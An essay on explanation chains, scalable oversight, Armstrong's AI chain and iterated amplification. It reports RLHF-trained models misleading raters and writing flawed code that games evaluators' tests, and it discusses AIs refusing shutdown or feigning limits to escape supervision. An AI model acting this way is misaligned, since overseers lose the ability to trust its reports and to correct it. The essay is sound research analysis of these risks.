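# Can a chain of AI models explain superhuman answers to people?

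## What it means for an AI's answer to be beyond human understanding

An AI system can produce answers that no person is able to follow, such as a mathematical proof, a computer program or a plan. The people who asked for the answer then have to decide whether to rely on something they cannot understand. One proposed remedy is an explanation chain, a sequence of models ordered from strongest to weakest. Each model explains the answer to the next, and the last explains it to a person. Each of these steps is a link, and the difference in ability between the explainer and the recipient is the link's capability gap. The hope is that it is easier to explain an answer across several small gaps than across one large one.

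OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) described people as "weak supervisors" of future models and raised the concern that these models might write millions of lines of code that even experts would struggle to understand. By the autumn of 2026, engineers and mathematicians already had AI outputs that were this hard to understand.

### Why human ratings run out

Developers make chatbots useful partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns from those ratings how to score outputs, and the developers then train the original model to score well. This rewards the model for giving answers that people approve of. Approval is a good guide to correctness only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, training favours answers that look right.

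*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF raised human approval of a model's answers while barely changing their correctness. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes each to judge a model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14 on programming. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming and, in one version of the reading task, from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from guessing.

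In the programming experiment, evaluators in a pilot wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them easy, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, out of an average of 34. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read.

These were small models and the raters were short of time, so strictly the experiment covers only raters who run out of attention. But a rater faced with an answer beyond any reader's ability is in much the same position, and extra time may not help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, then let them research its long answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The paper describes a "dependency trap"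 in which people most want AI where expert judgement is unreliable, but need expert judgement to know whether the AI is reliable there.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that when developers optimise for approval, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Scalable oversight now refers to methods by which a weaker overseer, human or machine, supervises a stronger AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares two definitions that show how the term's meaning has shifted. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making effective use of limited human oversight. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Bodkin and colleagues know of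 no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight method in production.

### The answer, assurance and understanding

Suppose a model writes a long program that passes every test its owners can devise, but none of their engineers can explain it. The owners have an answer, a program that does the job. They also have some assurance, meaning good reason to accept that an answer is right, whether or not they understand why. They lack understanding, which is a grasp of why the answer is right. People show understanding by explaining the answer in their own words, answering new questions about it and applying it to new cases. A chain of models could give the person at the end any of these three, but giving one does not guarantee the next.

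OpenAI seems to have code that its own engineers don't fully understand. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand*, quotes Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who recalls watching OpenAI engineers scroll through an AI-written kernel, the low-level code that runs part of a model on a graphics chip. Nanos said the engineers knew the hardware and the concepts but could not explain line by line what the code did. The AI had tested the code, and it was correct and fast. This is one visitor's recollection, and it doesn't establish whether the engineers could have understood the code with a week to study it.

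The programmer Robert C. Martin wrote in July 2026 about no longer reading agents' code at all and relying on a battery of tests instead. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) first wondered how anyone would then know that the code was correct, but then remembered that reading had never settled the question either, since programmers misread their own code and reviews miss defects. That point is fair, but the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment show the risk of relying on tests alone, which check only the cases they cover.

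In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner, who works at Anthropic, describes a more careful approach. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, was 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Over 11 days, many copies of Claude translated it into another language, Rust, adding more than a million lines. A test suite with a million assertions checked the result, and two other copies of Claude reviewed every line, seeing only the change and not the reasoning behind it. Sumner also had the new code mirror the old, file by file, so the team could keep maintaining it. The team could understand the new code mostly because people had written the original, which a model solving a new problem wouldn't have to copy from.

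Mathematics can provide much stronger assurance than software tests do. In Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, a small program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. But as *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out, the check certifies a formal statement, and a person still has to confirm that this statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

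Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, reaches almost the same three-way division by trying to state what mathematicians want from problem solving. The goal "Solve as many problems as possible" encourages wrong solutions, so Tao adds that solutions must be verified. Nobody may be able to follow a verified proof, so he also requires that the community be able to understand it. In August, Tao warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human could explain. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the AI proof reached mathematicians in roughly that state in November.

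*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) dismisses an unreadable machine-checked proof as a single bit of information, verified or not verified. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) also denies that formal correctness is enough, but grants that some formal proofs may offer an unfamiliar kind of understanding. A person does get only one bit from the checker's verdict, but the proof file contains every step, so a model that can read it has far more to pass on.

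Understanding has to be tested, since people often believe they understand things they don't. Bodkin and colleagues propose something like a thesis defence for AI laboratories, in which the staff responsible for a piece of work explain it to an auditor without AI help. If they cannot, development stops. The auditors would demand thorough understanding of a system's design and behaviour, but not an explanation of why a trained model acts as it does, because nobody in the industry can give one.

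The person at the end of a chain of models doesn't need to be able to produce the answer, only to check something about it. Much of the field relies on the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one, but how far this holds depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, such as judging what an experiment implies, where reasonable experts may disagree. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, so a person can't reliably check an answer, however clearly it is explained.

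### The chain, link by link

Write M4 for the strongest model, M1 for the weakest and P for the person:

M4 → M3 → M2 → M1 → P

M4 produces the answer and writes an explanation, E4, for M3. M3 restates it for M2 as E3, M2 restates that for M1 as E2, and M1 writes E1 for P. The answer stays the same throughout, but the explanation changes. Each link includes a check. For example, M2 might have to correctly answer questions from M3 that E3 does not answer outright before passing anything on to M1.

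Every explanation has to be legible, so that a weaker reader can follow and check it, and faithful, so that it gives the real grounds of the answer rather than a plausible story. A receiver can do a lot to test legibility by trying to use the text. Faithfulness is harder to test, because comparing E3 with E4 takes somebody able to read both, and M2 needed E3 because E4 was too hard. P reads only E1 and has to trust checks further up the chain that P could not repeat.

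If each of the four links preserves the real grounds nine times in ten, and failures are independent, the grounds reach P intact about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). But the failures are probably not independent. Bowkis and colleagues note that shared weights, data and training methods make AI systems' errors correlated. They are writing about safety research, but the same problem applies here. If M3 misses a flaw in E4, M2 and M1 will probably miss it too, so four passed checks may provide little more assurance than one.

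### Climbing and descending

In the chain described above, stronger models explain answers to weaker ones. Most published proposals work in the other direction, with weaker models helping to train or supervise stronger ones. In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, a small model supplied the training labels for a larger one. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which Agent 0 gathers evidence that Agent 1 is not covertly pursuing its own goals, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability.

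Making a model trustworthy and explaining its answers are separate problems. After a successful climb, people could have reason to trust a model but still have no idea why any particular answer is right. If a descent starts from an untrustworthy model, it could give them a clear explanation of a false answer. The climbing proposals are relevant to explanation mainly because a descent could use parts of them.

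Iterated amplification supplies two of these, decomposition and distillation. Decomposition means splitting a hard question into easier ones whose answers settle it. In a descent, it could cut an explanation into pieces small enough for the next reader. Distillation means training one model to give directly the answers that a slower process produces. This saves time but can hide the intermediate steps an explainer would want to show. Recursive reward modelling, in which models help people judge other models, suggests how to score explanations too hard to rate unaided. Debate adds a judge, the weaker party, who reads arguments about an answer and decides whether to accept it. The judge can be a human or a model, and P has this role at the bottom of the chain.

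Engineers already use something like a link in such a chain, without drawing on any of this theory. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says that staff now have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another copy has written, and that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. There is virtually no capability gap between two copies of the same model, so the whole gap lies in the last step, from Astra to the engineer.

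### Three ways an answer can be hard to follow

The plainest way for an answer to be beyond human understanding is to be too long. A program can be more than anyone will read even if every line is easy. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) uses the title phrase for the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. Bodkin and colleagues expect sheer volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes things that experts could not understand in principle.

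The length of an answer depends on what its reader already knows. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests measuring a proof's size against a shared library of definitions and theorems. Concepts such as groups or modular forms then add to the proof's size only if it has to build them from scratch. Letovsky adds that a model can bloat a proof by repeating a pattern instead of naming it, in which case a good explainer could shorten the text without losing anything.

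Answers that use unfamiliar concepts are harder to explain. If M4 reasons with a concept that M3 lacks, M3 must either learn it or read an argument that spells it out at every use. Each reader down the chain knows fewer concepts, so on Letovsky's measure explanations will tend to get longer unless the explainers teach new concepts or leave things out. Bowkis and colleagues expect some future arguments to rest on concepts alien to human ones. AI and human reasoning already show mild signs of divergence. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and finds that they are more likely to differ where the proofs are more complex. Because Euclid's geometry is familiar to people, this is evidence of different habits more than of alien concepts.

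The last difficulty is that a model may never have put its grounds for an answer into words. It may rely on patterns learned from large amounts of data, as an experienced doctor may sense that a patient is ill before being able to say why. This is less of a problem for a formal proof, because its steps establish the theorem however the model found them, but a reader still may not see why anyone would think of those steps. Tao observes that human authors leave traces of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down and convey much of a field's unwritten knowledge. AI prose lacks these traces, and often covers trivial points at length and the novel part too briefly.

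Training gives models little incentive to produce answers that people can follow. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that in mathematics the most important reward is the proof checker's verdict, which is the same whether or not the proof is legible. Developers could also reward legibility. But when an answer rests on a learned pattern that can't be put into words, M4 can meet a demand for reasons by composing some afterwards, and M3 may find them easy to follow even though M4 didn't use them to reach the answer.

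## Armstrong's chain of AIs, and whether understanding can be passed on in steps

In 2007 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote a paper called "Chaining God", which proposed connecting people to a superhuman AI through a series of intermediate ones. The paper starts from the worry that the idea of limited humans guiding a supremely intelligent machine looks ridiculous. Armstrong proposed that people begin with an AI they could understand well enough to trust. That AI would check a more capable one and vouch for it, which would then do the same for its own successor, and so on up to what he called a "GodAI". Armstrong's message *Chaining God* (2008), which announced the paper to a mailing list, describes a chain of "gradually lesser intelligences stretching back down to us".

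### How trust climbs the chain

According to an early version of a wiki entry on the proposal, which Alex_Altair created, each AI in Armstrong's chain stays at its own level after producing a successor, so that it can go on talking to its makers. In the usual picture of a self-improving AI, by contrast, one system keeps rewriting itself, and the early version that people understood disappears. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong presented an incremental approach like the chain as a way to reduce the hard problem of "friendliness", meaning an AI that does not wipe people out and does them good, to "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

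In this scheme, people mostly get assurance rather than understanding, but one part of the plan is closer to an explanation chain. The GodAI would work out the likely consequences of particular moral systems, and people would decide whether those consequences were acceptable. Armstrong thinks people are clueless at predicting where some decisions will lead but good at judging the results. For this to work, the description of a possible future must be both understandable and faithful. If it left out the one feature people would have objected to, they would still approve that future. Armstrong calls the procedure "political" because the outcome depends on the decisions people make along the way and on how they make them.

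The current wiki entry, *AGI Chaining*, by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, lists what Armstrong thought could go wrong. If an AI at any level declares itself untrustworthy, or someone else declares it so, the chain should gather diagnostic information and people should start again. They should also start again if the chain passes its integrity checks but behaves badly anyway. If the AIs refuse to shut down and can stop people from forcing them to, people can only negotiate and hope for the best. According to the entry, "we're probably doomed" if the chain breaks invisibly.

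Even when nothing has obviously gone wrong, an AI at some level may report that the chain slows it down too much for further progress. People will at least have done some safe research by then, and they can either accept the limit or accept an AI they have no good reason to trust. This may be the hardest case to handle, because an AI that the chain really is holding back and an AI trying to escape supervision could make the same report, and the people at the bottom of the chain are the least able to tell them apart.

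Armstrong admits that the chain has serious drawbacks even if everything works. Each AI can improve on its maker only as far as the maker can still understand it. Supervision at every level slows development, and each restart has to begin with an AI simple enough for people to understand. Since the chain learns only from present human values, Armstrong doubts that it would produce anything near the best possible future. Alex_Altair adds that requiring consent from the bottom of the chain before the top may act causes delay. An explanation chain would also cause delay if nobody may act on an answer until P has understood it.

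The plan also assumes that a mind can reliably judge one slightly more capable than itself. *daisy chaining epsilon step verifiers*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a chain in which human ability is H, the nth system has ability H + ne for some small step e, and each system verifies only the next one up. The poster then came to doubt the idea, because it works only if verification is easier than deception, and even a more intelligent person often can't tell whether a less intelligent one is lying. The post concludes that perhaps the chain only works downward, from more capable systems to less capable ones.

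That only partly helps with explanations, which pass from stronger models to weaker ones. M4 can test whether M3 has understood an answer, since M4 already has the answer and can set questions about it. But M3 also has to judge whether M4's explanation is honest, so a weaker model is still judging a stronger one, as in Armstrong's chain.

### What survives a series of links

If each link independently keeps an explanation intact with probability p, as in the earlier four-link example, a chain of n links keeps it intact with probability pⁿ. With ten links at 95% each, the explanation stays intact about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). For a ten-link chain to reach 90%, each link would have to succeed about 99% of the time. If p were the same however large the gap in ability between explainer and listener, a single direct explanation would be more reliable than any chain.

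The reason for having a chain is that p should rise as the gap at each link shrinks. A simple formula shows the trade-off. It is only an illustration, with made-up values for a and b:

chance of success = exp(−(an + b/n))

Every link costs a fixed loss a, since any restatement can drop or garble something, even between equals. The loss from crossing the whole gap at once is b. Splitting the gap into n equal steps reduces that loss to b/n, provided that the loss at a link grows with the square of its gap. Each link then loses b/n², and n links together lose b/n. (The losses add up in the exponent because the chances of success multiply.)

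With a = 0.02 and b = 1, a chain of one link succeeds with probability 0.36, a chain of seven with 0.75, and a chain of twenty with 0.64. The best number of links is √(b/a), or about seven here. Adding more lowers the chance of success because the harm from extra restatements outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

The result changes if loss is proportional to the gap. Each of n links then loses b/n, so the total is b for any number of links. Since each link also adds a fixed loss, the best chain has one link. The case for explanation chains therefore depends on one large gap causing more loss than several small gaps of the same total size. This seems plausible from ordinary teaching, where listeners miss a few details if a lecture is slightly too advanced but can't follow any of it if it is far too advanced. Experiments would have to show whether the same is true of models.

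Catching errors at each link can matter more than the number of links. Suppose each receiver runs a check that catches 80% of failed explanations and never rejects a good one. After a rejection, the explainer tries again, with the same chance of success, until an explanation passes. The table shows the chance that the content reaches the end of the chain intact.

| Links | Loss grows with the square of the gap | Loss proportional to the gap | Square of the gap, with checks |
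|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.91 |

One link with checks does almost as well as seven without them. But catching 80% of failures is hard, particularly when an explanation is clear but wrong. Failures that get past every check are Armstrong's invisible breaks. Repeated attempts also carry a risk that isn't included in the table. An explainer that keeps trying until something passes may learn what passes, as the model in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment did.

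The formula also assumes that developers can make the steps equal. *daisy chaining epsilon step verifiers* raises the possibility that they can't, because developers control a system's computing power directly but its intelligence only indirectly. If intelligence jumps at some point as computing power grows, one link will have to cross a large gap however the others are placed. Suppose one of the seven links has to cross half the total gap and the other six share the rest equally. With the same made-up values and no checks, the chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.65, and adding more links elsewhere would raise it only slightly. The post also notes that very small steps might require more systems than anyone could afford to run. Experiments on nested oversight, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones over several steps, have since produced measured success rates.

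### Whether words can pass on understanding

Multiplying probabilities assumes that an explanation either arrives intact or doesn't. Philosophers of testimony, who study what people can learn from one another's words, mostly agree that ordinary knowledge can be passed on this way. If a friend who knows that a flight is late says so, the listener usually comes to know it too. But these philosophers disagree about whether understanding can be passed on in the same way.

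Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, uses a corkscrew to illustrate the question of whether understanding can be passed on. Handing someone a corkscrew is plainly giving it to them, but taking it apart and handing them a box of pieces arguably isn't, and the more assembly the pieces need, the less it looks like giving. Those who doubt that understanding can be passed on think it always arrives in pieces that the recipient has to put together.

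*Testifying Understanding* (Boyd 2017) quotes Linda Zagzebski's view that one person can give another understanding only indirectly, as when a good teacher "can sometimes recreate the conditions" that produce it. The classicist and philosopher Myles Burnyeat, whom Grimm quotes, made a similar point about mathematics. A schoolboy may know on good authority that certain propositions prove a theorem and still not see how they fit together, and nobody else can see it for him. A mathematician who has a Lean-checked proof but no idea why it works is in much the same position.

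Alison Hills gives a more precise account. Let p be some fact and q the reason for it. According to Hills, someone who understands why p can do six things:

- follow another person's explanation of why p
- explain why p in their own words
- conclude that p from the information that q
- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case
- give q as the explanation when told that p
- give the matching explanation in a similar case

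For example, someone who understands that a window broke because a heavy brick hit it can work out that a raindrop would not have broken it. Hills argues that these are abilities, and that people rarely acquire an ability, such as swimming, from words alone.

If Hills is right, the problem is worse for a chain than for a single conversation, because M2 has to take in E3 and then write E2, explaining the answer in its own words to a weaker reader. If M2 knows only that the answer is right for the reason M3 gave, it can repeat E3 but can't reliably adapt it. From that link on, the chain passes down at best knowledge without understanding, and P may end up like Burnyeat's schoolboy.

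Boyd replies that understanding seems impossible to pass on because philosophers concentrate on things that are difficult to understand. The sentence "move the paddle to hit the square" is enough to explain how to play the video game Pong. A listener who knows roughly what a video game is and takes in that sentence has done all the grasping that Pong requires. Boyd accepts that one person can't hand over the act of grasping to another. But listeners can fit new information into a network of connections they already grasp, and then they need no further effort. How easy something is to understand also depends on the listener. Boyd's students find it hard to understand how to prove a theorem in predicate logic, which he finds easy.

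This is probably the best philosophical support for an explanation chain. Boyd does not claim that words alone can pass on difficult understanding. But if the gap at each link is small enough, each explanation might be easy for its reader, and no link would have to pass on difficult understanding all at once. The last link is likely to be the weak point, because how easy an explanation is depends largely on the reader's background knowledge, and a model that reasons no better than P may still know far more mathematics. P could then need years of study to understand an explanation that is easy for M1.

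Grimm also complains that philosophers rely on too few kinds of example, and offers everyday ones. In one, someone asks why a dish is so spicy and is told that the cook put jalapeños in it. In another, a loudspeaker at Paddington Station announces that a passenger's illness has delayed the train and that a bus is waiting upstairs, and everyone on the platform understands why they are waiting and how to get to King's Cross. Grimm anticipates the objection that the understanding in such cases is trivial. The objection has some force for explanation chains, since a superhuman proof is more like a whole subject than a reason for a late train. Gordon (2017), in *Social Epistemology and the Acquisition of Understanding*, argues that understanding of a subject matter can't plausibly pass from speaker to hearer. An explainer could break the proof into thousands of facts as simple as the one about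 the jalapeños, and P might easily understand each of them but would still have to see how they fit together.

Another argument against passing on understanding is that understanding is an intellectual achievement, and nothing that people simply pick up from others is an achievement. Hazlett's *Understanding and Testimony* reports objections to both premises. Someone who comes home to find a dog chewing a scrap of a shredded pillow understands what happened without achieving anything. Learning a fact from an expert can also take work, since the listener has to grasp the concepts, interpret what the expert means and judge whether the expert is credible. *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?* (Malfatti, 2020) also rejects an argument based on the greater effort that understanding takes. These replies weaken the general case against passing on understanding, but Hazlett sets mathematical understanding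 aside because it raises further questions. That omission matters here because the most striking superhuman answers so far are proofs.

Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, tries to explain why the same words help one listener and not another. She pictures each person's beliefs as a web. A new fact makes no sense to someone if it doesn't follow from the rest of the web, contradicts something there, or connects to nothing. A good explanation fixes the problem, for example by supplying a missing premise or persuading the listener to drop a mistaken belief. On this account, M3 needs information about what M2 already believes, so just shortening E4 isn't enough. M2 in turn needs information about what M1 believes. The account also shows how an unfaithful explanation could succeed, because a false story can fit a reader's web very well. Malfatti sees a need to strengthen the model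 against the charge that it is too subjective.

### A teacher who doesn't believe the lesson

In a chain, models that didn't find the answer do most of the explaining, so it would help to know whether they need to understand it themselves. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, argues that in one sense an explainer doesn't need to. She imagines Lilith, a science teacher who privately denies that people are warming the climate. Lilith reads the scientific reports, masters the theory and teaches it well. Malfatti holds that Lilith doesn't understand climate change, because she rejects the best account of it, but that her students, who trust her and believe what she teaches, come to understand it.

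Lilith can do this only because she understands the theory, which for Malfatti means meeting six conditions. She knows which claims belong to the theory and how they depend on each other, draws the right inferences from them, and can use them to make predictions. She can also describe what the world would be like if the theory were true, and which mechanisms would produce what people observe. This standard is demanding for M3, M2 and M1, but it can be tested. Researchers could ask each one questions that require an inference or a prediction its explanation never stated. In a similar test, researchers showed grandmasters chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and then tested them on new positions.

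One objection is that Lilith only relays what climate scientists already understand. Malfatti replies by extending the story. Lilith's sister, who studies animals in India, tells her about a surge in the rat population there. Lilith works out that, if the theory is right, heat and a shortage of water have probably killed off the cats that used to eat the rats. Suppose she is correct. When she tells her students, they become the first people to understand the surge, since Lilith still rejects the theory and no scientist has looked into it. In an explanation chain, the objection doesn't matter as long as M4 understands its own answer, because the other models only need to relay that understanding. The extended story is relevant if M4 reached the answer through a learned pattern it can't put into words, because some model further down the chain would then have to supply an understanding that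 no model above it had.

Lilith's students believe the theory because they assume that she does, and she lets them think so. They end up with the truth because the theory is good. A teacher who knew a false theory equally well, such as the old chemistry of phlogiston, could teach it just as clearly. P's ability to follow and use an explanation therefore doesn't assure P that it is correct. That assurance has to come from somewhere else, such as a proof checker or a test against the world.

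In 2025, Baggio took up the same question for AI, asking whether systems that may lack knowledge or understanding can still produce them in their users. The obstacle he examines is a family of "counter-closure" principles, according to which, roughly, listeners can't get from a speaker what the speaker doesn't have. If Malfatti is right about Lilith, the simplest such principle is false for understanding.

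### Whether some ideas are closed to people

All of this assumes that P could understand the answer if the explanation were good enough. The philosopher Colin McGinn doubts that people can understand everything. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat can't, and a person may be able to grasp things that a monkey can't. McGinn sees no reason to think that human minds have no such limits.

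McGinn's main example is the link between the brain and consciousness. People can introspect on their consciousness but not on the brain processes behind it, and when they observe the brain, they find nothing that looks like consciousness. The concepts scientists invent to explain what they observe about the brain stay too close to those observations to explain the link. McGinn concludes that some natural property does connect the two, but that people can't conceive of it.

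If an AI's answer depended on a concept of that kind, no number of links would help. However small the steps, some receiver, either P or an AI above P in the chain, would be the first that could not form the concept. P could still have assurance, for instance from a long record of correct predictions, without understanding the answer.

The best reply is probably Daniel Dennett's in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Monkeys can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, so the subject doesn't puzzle them. People do understand the questions McGinn thinks they can't answer, and language lets them understand an unlimited number of new sentences. A defender of McGinn can respond that asking a question takes fewer concepts than answering it. An ancient Greek could ask why the sun shines without the concepts to describe nuclear fusion. That is true, but later generations acquired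 those concepts, and students now learn them at school.

The physicist David Deutsch goes much further than Dennett. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. A general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds have a similar universality, so a more advanced mind could differ from a human one only in speed and memory, and people can use tools to make up for both. He considers the claim that some part of nature is beyond human explanation no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

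The obvious objection is that carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. With enough time and paper, a person could work through every step of M4's calculations by hand and learn nothing about why the answer is right. John Searle made this point in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following rules for manipulating Chinese characters. Deutsch can answer that his claim also rests on people's ability to invent and criticise explanations, not just to run programs. People have repeatedly used this ability to acquire concepts their ancestors lacked. This is a good answer to the claim that human concepts are fixed, but it doesn't show that people can keep acquiring new ones without limit.

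Even if Deutsch is right that human minds are universal, an explanation might take a person four hundred years to absorb. It would be open to human minds in his sense but useless to anyone alive. Tools may not help much either, since the more of an argument P leaves to a computer's memory, the less of it P grasps. The dispute is also hard to settle by experiment. If a chain fails to make P understand an answer, McGinn's supporters can suspect that the answer is closed to human minds, while Deutsch's can ask for a better explanation and more time. A success would show only that the particular answer was never closed to people.

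## Iterated amplification and answers built from small pieces

An explanation that would take one person four hundred years to absorb might still be manageable if many people shared the work. Iterated amplification, a method for training models, builds on this idea. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed it for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which no single person can perform or judge well. A model can't learn much from a policy's results if they take years to arrive. It could be trained on a quick substitute, such as how satisfied users say they are, but Wen and colleagues later showed that a model can learn to raise its ratings without doing the job any better. Christiano and colleagues instead let a person tackle hard questions with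 help from copies of the model being trained.

### The loop

Call the person H and the model X. One round of training goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q.
2. H writes a smaller question that would help with Q, and a copy of X answers it. H reads the answer, writes another question, and carries on for a fixed number of subquestions.
3. H uses the subanswers to write an answer A to Q.
4. The developers train X to give A directly when it receives Q.
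5. The next round starts with the improved X.

Steps 2 and 3 are the amplification, because H and several copies of X can together do slightly more than X can alone. Step 4 is the distillation. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the whole loop in one line, where A[n] is the model after n rounds:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

At first X answers at random and is no help, but H can answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help, H can then answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. The team can be inefficient, since X can still learn from it even if ten copies of X do only 10% better than one. Because people are slow and expensive, a second model learns to imitate H's part and produces most of the training data.

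AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned in a similar way, by training a network to imitate the results of a slower search. The rules of chess determine who wins, but in iterated amplification the only standard for a good answer is how H chooses to split questions and combine the answers.

### A question taken apart

One of the test tasks in the 2018 paper was to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same rearrangement. A small version shows how the splitting works. Suppose a machine shuffles seven cards in the same way each time. It moves the card in place 1 to place 3, the card in 3 to 5, 5 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6, and 6 to 1. Where is the card from place 1 after 13 shuffles? The paper's rule is to halve the number of shuffles, and to add a single shuffle at the end if the number is odd:

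- 13 shuffles from place 1: place 6
  - 6 shuffles from place 1: place 6
    - 3 shuffles from place 1: place 7
    - 3 shuffles from place 7: place 6
  - 6 shuffles from place 6: place 4
    - 3 shuffles from place 6: place 5
    - 3 shuffles from place 5: place 4
  - 1 shuffle from place 4: place 6

Each question about three shuffles splits into three questions about single shuffles, which H can look up. Nobody has to write out the whole tree during training. By the time X is ready to learn about 13 shuffles, it can answer questions about six directly, so H only has to ask X two of those and look up the one remaining shuffle.

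Christiano and colleagues also sketch how to break down a messier question, which of two public transit designs is better. H could ask about each design's usefulness, cost and risks. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to weigh costs now against costs later. Weighing costs over time splits further into interest rates, the returns on other uses of the money, and how patient people are.

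With the cards, anyone can prove that the answers to the smaller questions settle the larger one. The transit question has no such proof. H has to make a value judgement each time H combines the answers, and could weigh delays and building costs badly even with accurate figures for both. H could also forget to ask about something important, and no subanswer would reveal the omission.

### The 2018 experiments

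Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five tasks that a short program can split into smaller problems. One was the repeated rearrangement. In the other four, X had to evaluate chains of variable assignments, add up the values of a function over a pattern of inputs, find the shortest path between two points in a network, and find the label of a group of connected points. X was a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, and a hand-written program stood in for H. The problems started at size 8 and grew to size 64 as X's accuracy improved.

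Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers, and it used about twice as much computation per question. It learned to split problems using between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

These results show that a model can learn from its own combined answers without its answers becoming nonsense. As the paper acknowledges, they don't show that people can split interesting real questions into smaller ones, because the program already had a perfect way to split each question. The program also got correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where a single shuffle moves a card. An expert splitting up a policy question would often have to rely on doubtful facts even for the simplest parts.

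The method wasn't meant to produce explanations, and distillation removes the steps an explanation would need. According to the paper, the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", and the finished model may solve the problem in a completely different way. The researchers count this as an advantage because solving a problem whole is often more efficient than solving it in parts. But a person who questions the finished X gets only an answer. If asked for the steps, X can produce a sensible tree of subquestions that it never used. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified team also inspects the model during training. That could give people more assurance about X, but it wouldn't restore the missing steps.

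### HCH and the view from the top

In 2016 Christiano had described what the loop would approach if every distillation were perfect. He imagined a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

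In a finite version of the tree, if every Hugh asks ten subquestions and there are six levels below the top, there are 1,111,111 Hughs. If each works for an hour, together they do more than 500 years of full-time work, though the Hugh at the top works for only one hour.

All the Hughs are equally able, so unlike an explanation chain, the tree has no capability gap. It adds working time, which makes it a promising way to deal with answers that are too long, such as a million lines of simple code. It helps less with unfamiliar concepts, because if no Hugh has the concept, one of them has to invent it and teach it to the others in messages they can read within the hour.

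The Hugh at the top has an answer and ten subanswers. If somebody kept records, he also has a million steps, each simple enough for him to check. He can explain why the ten subanswers settle the question, and he may be able to answer some new questions about how they fit together. But he can't explain why the seventh subanswer is true without reading into that branch, and reading every branch would take him 500 years. Mathematicians are often in this position when they follow the outline of a proof and trust other people's lemmas, though usually someone understands the whole argument for an ordinary lemma. There may be no such person for a subanswer in the tree.

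He could check a few steps at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study when small checks like this justify accepting a claim. One of their examples is an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule must meet 1,000 requirements and breaks one, the organiser has to check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. People also make mistakes, so more checks make them more likely to reject a correct claim. A reader who wrongly rejects one sound step in fifty will reject a flawless fifty-step argument about 64% of the time if he checks every step.

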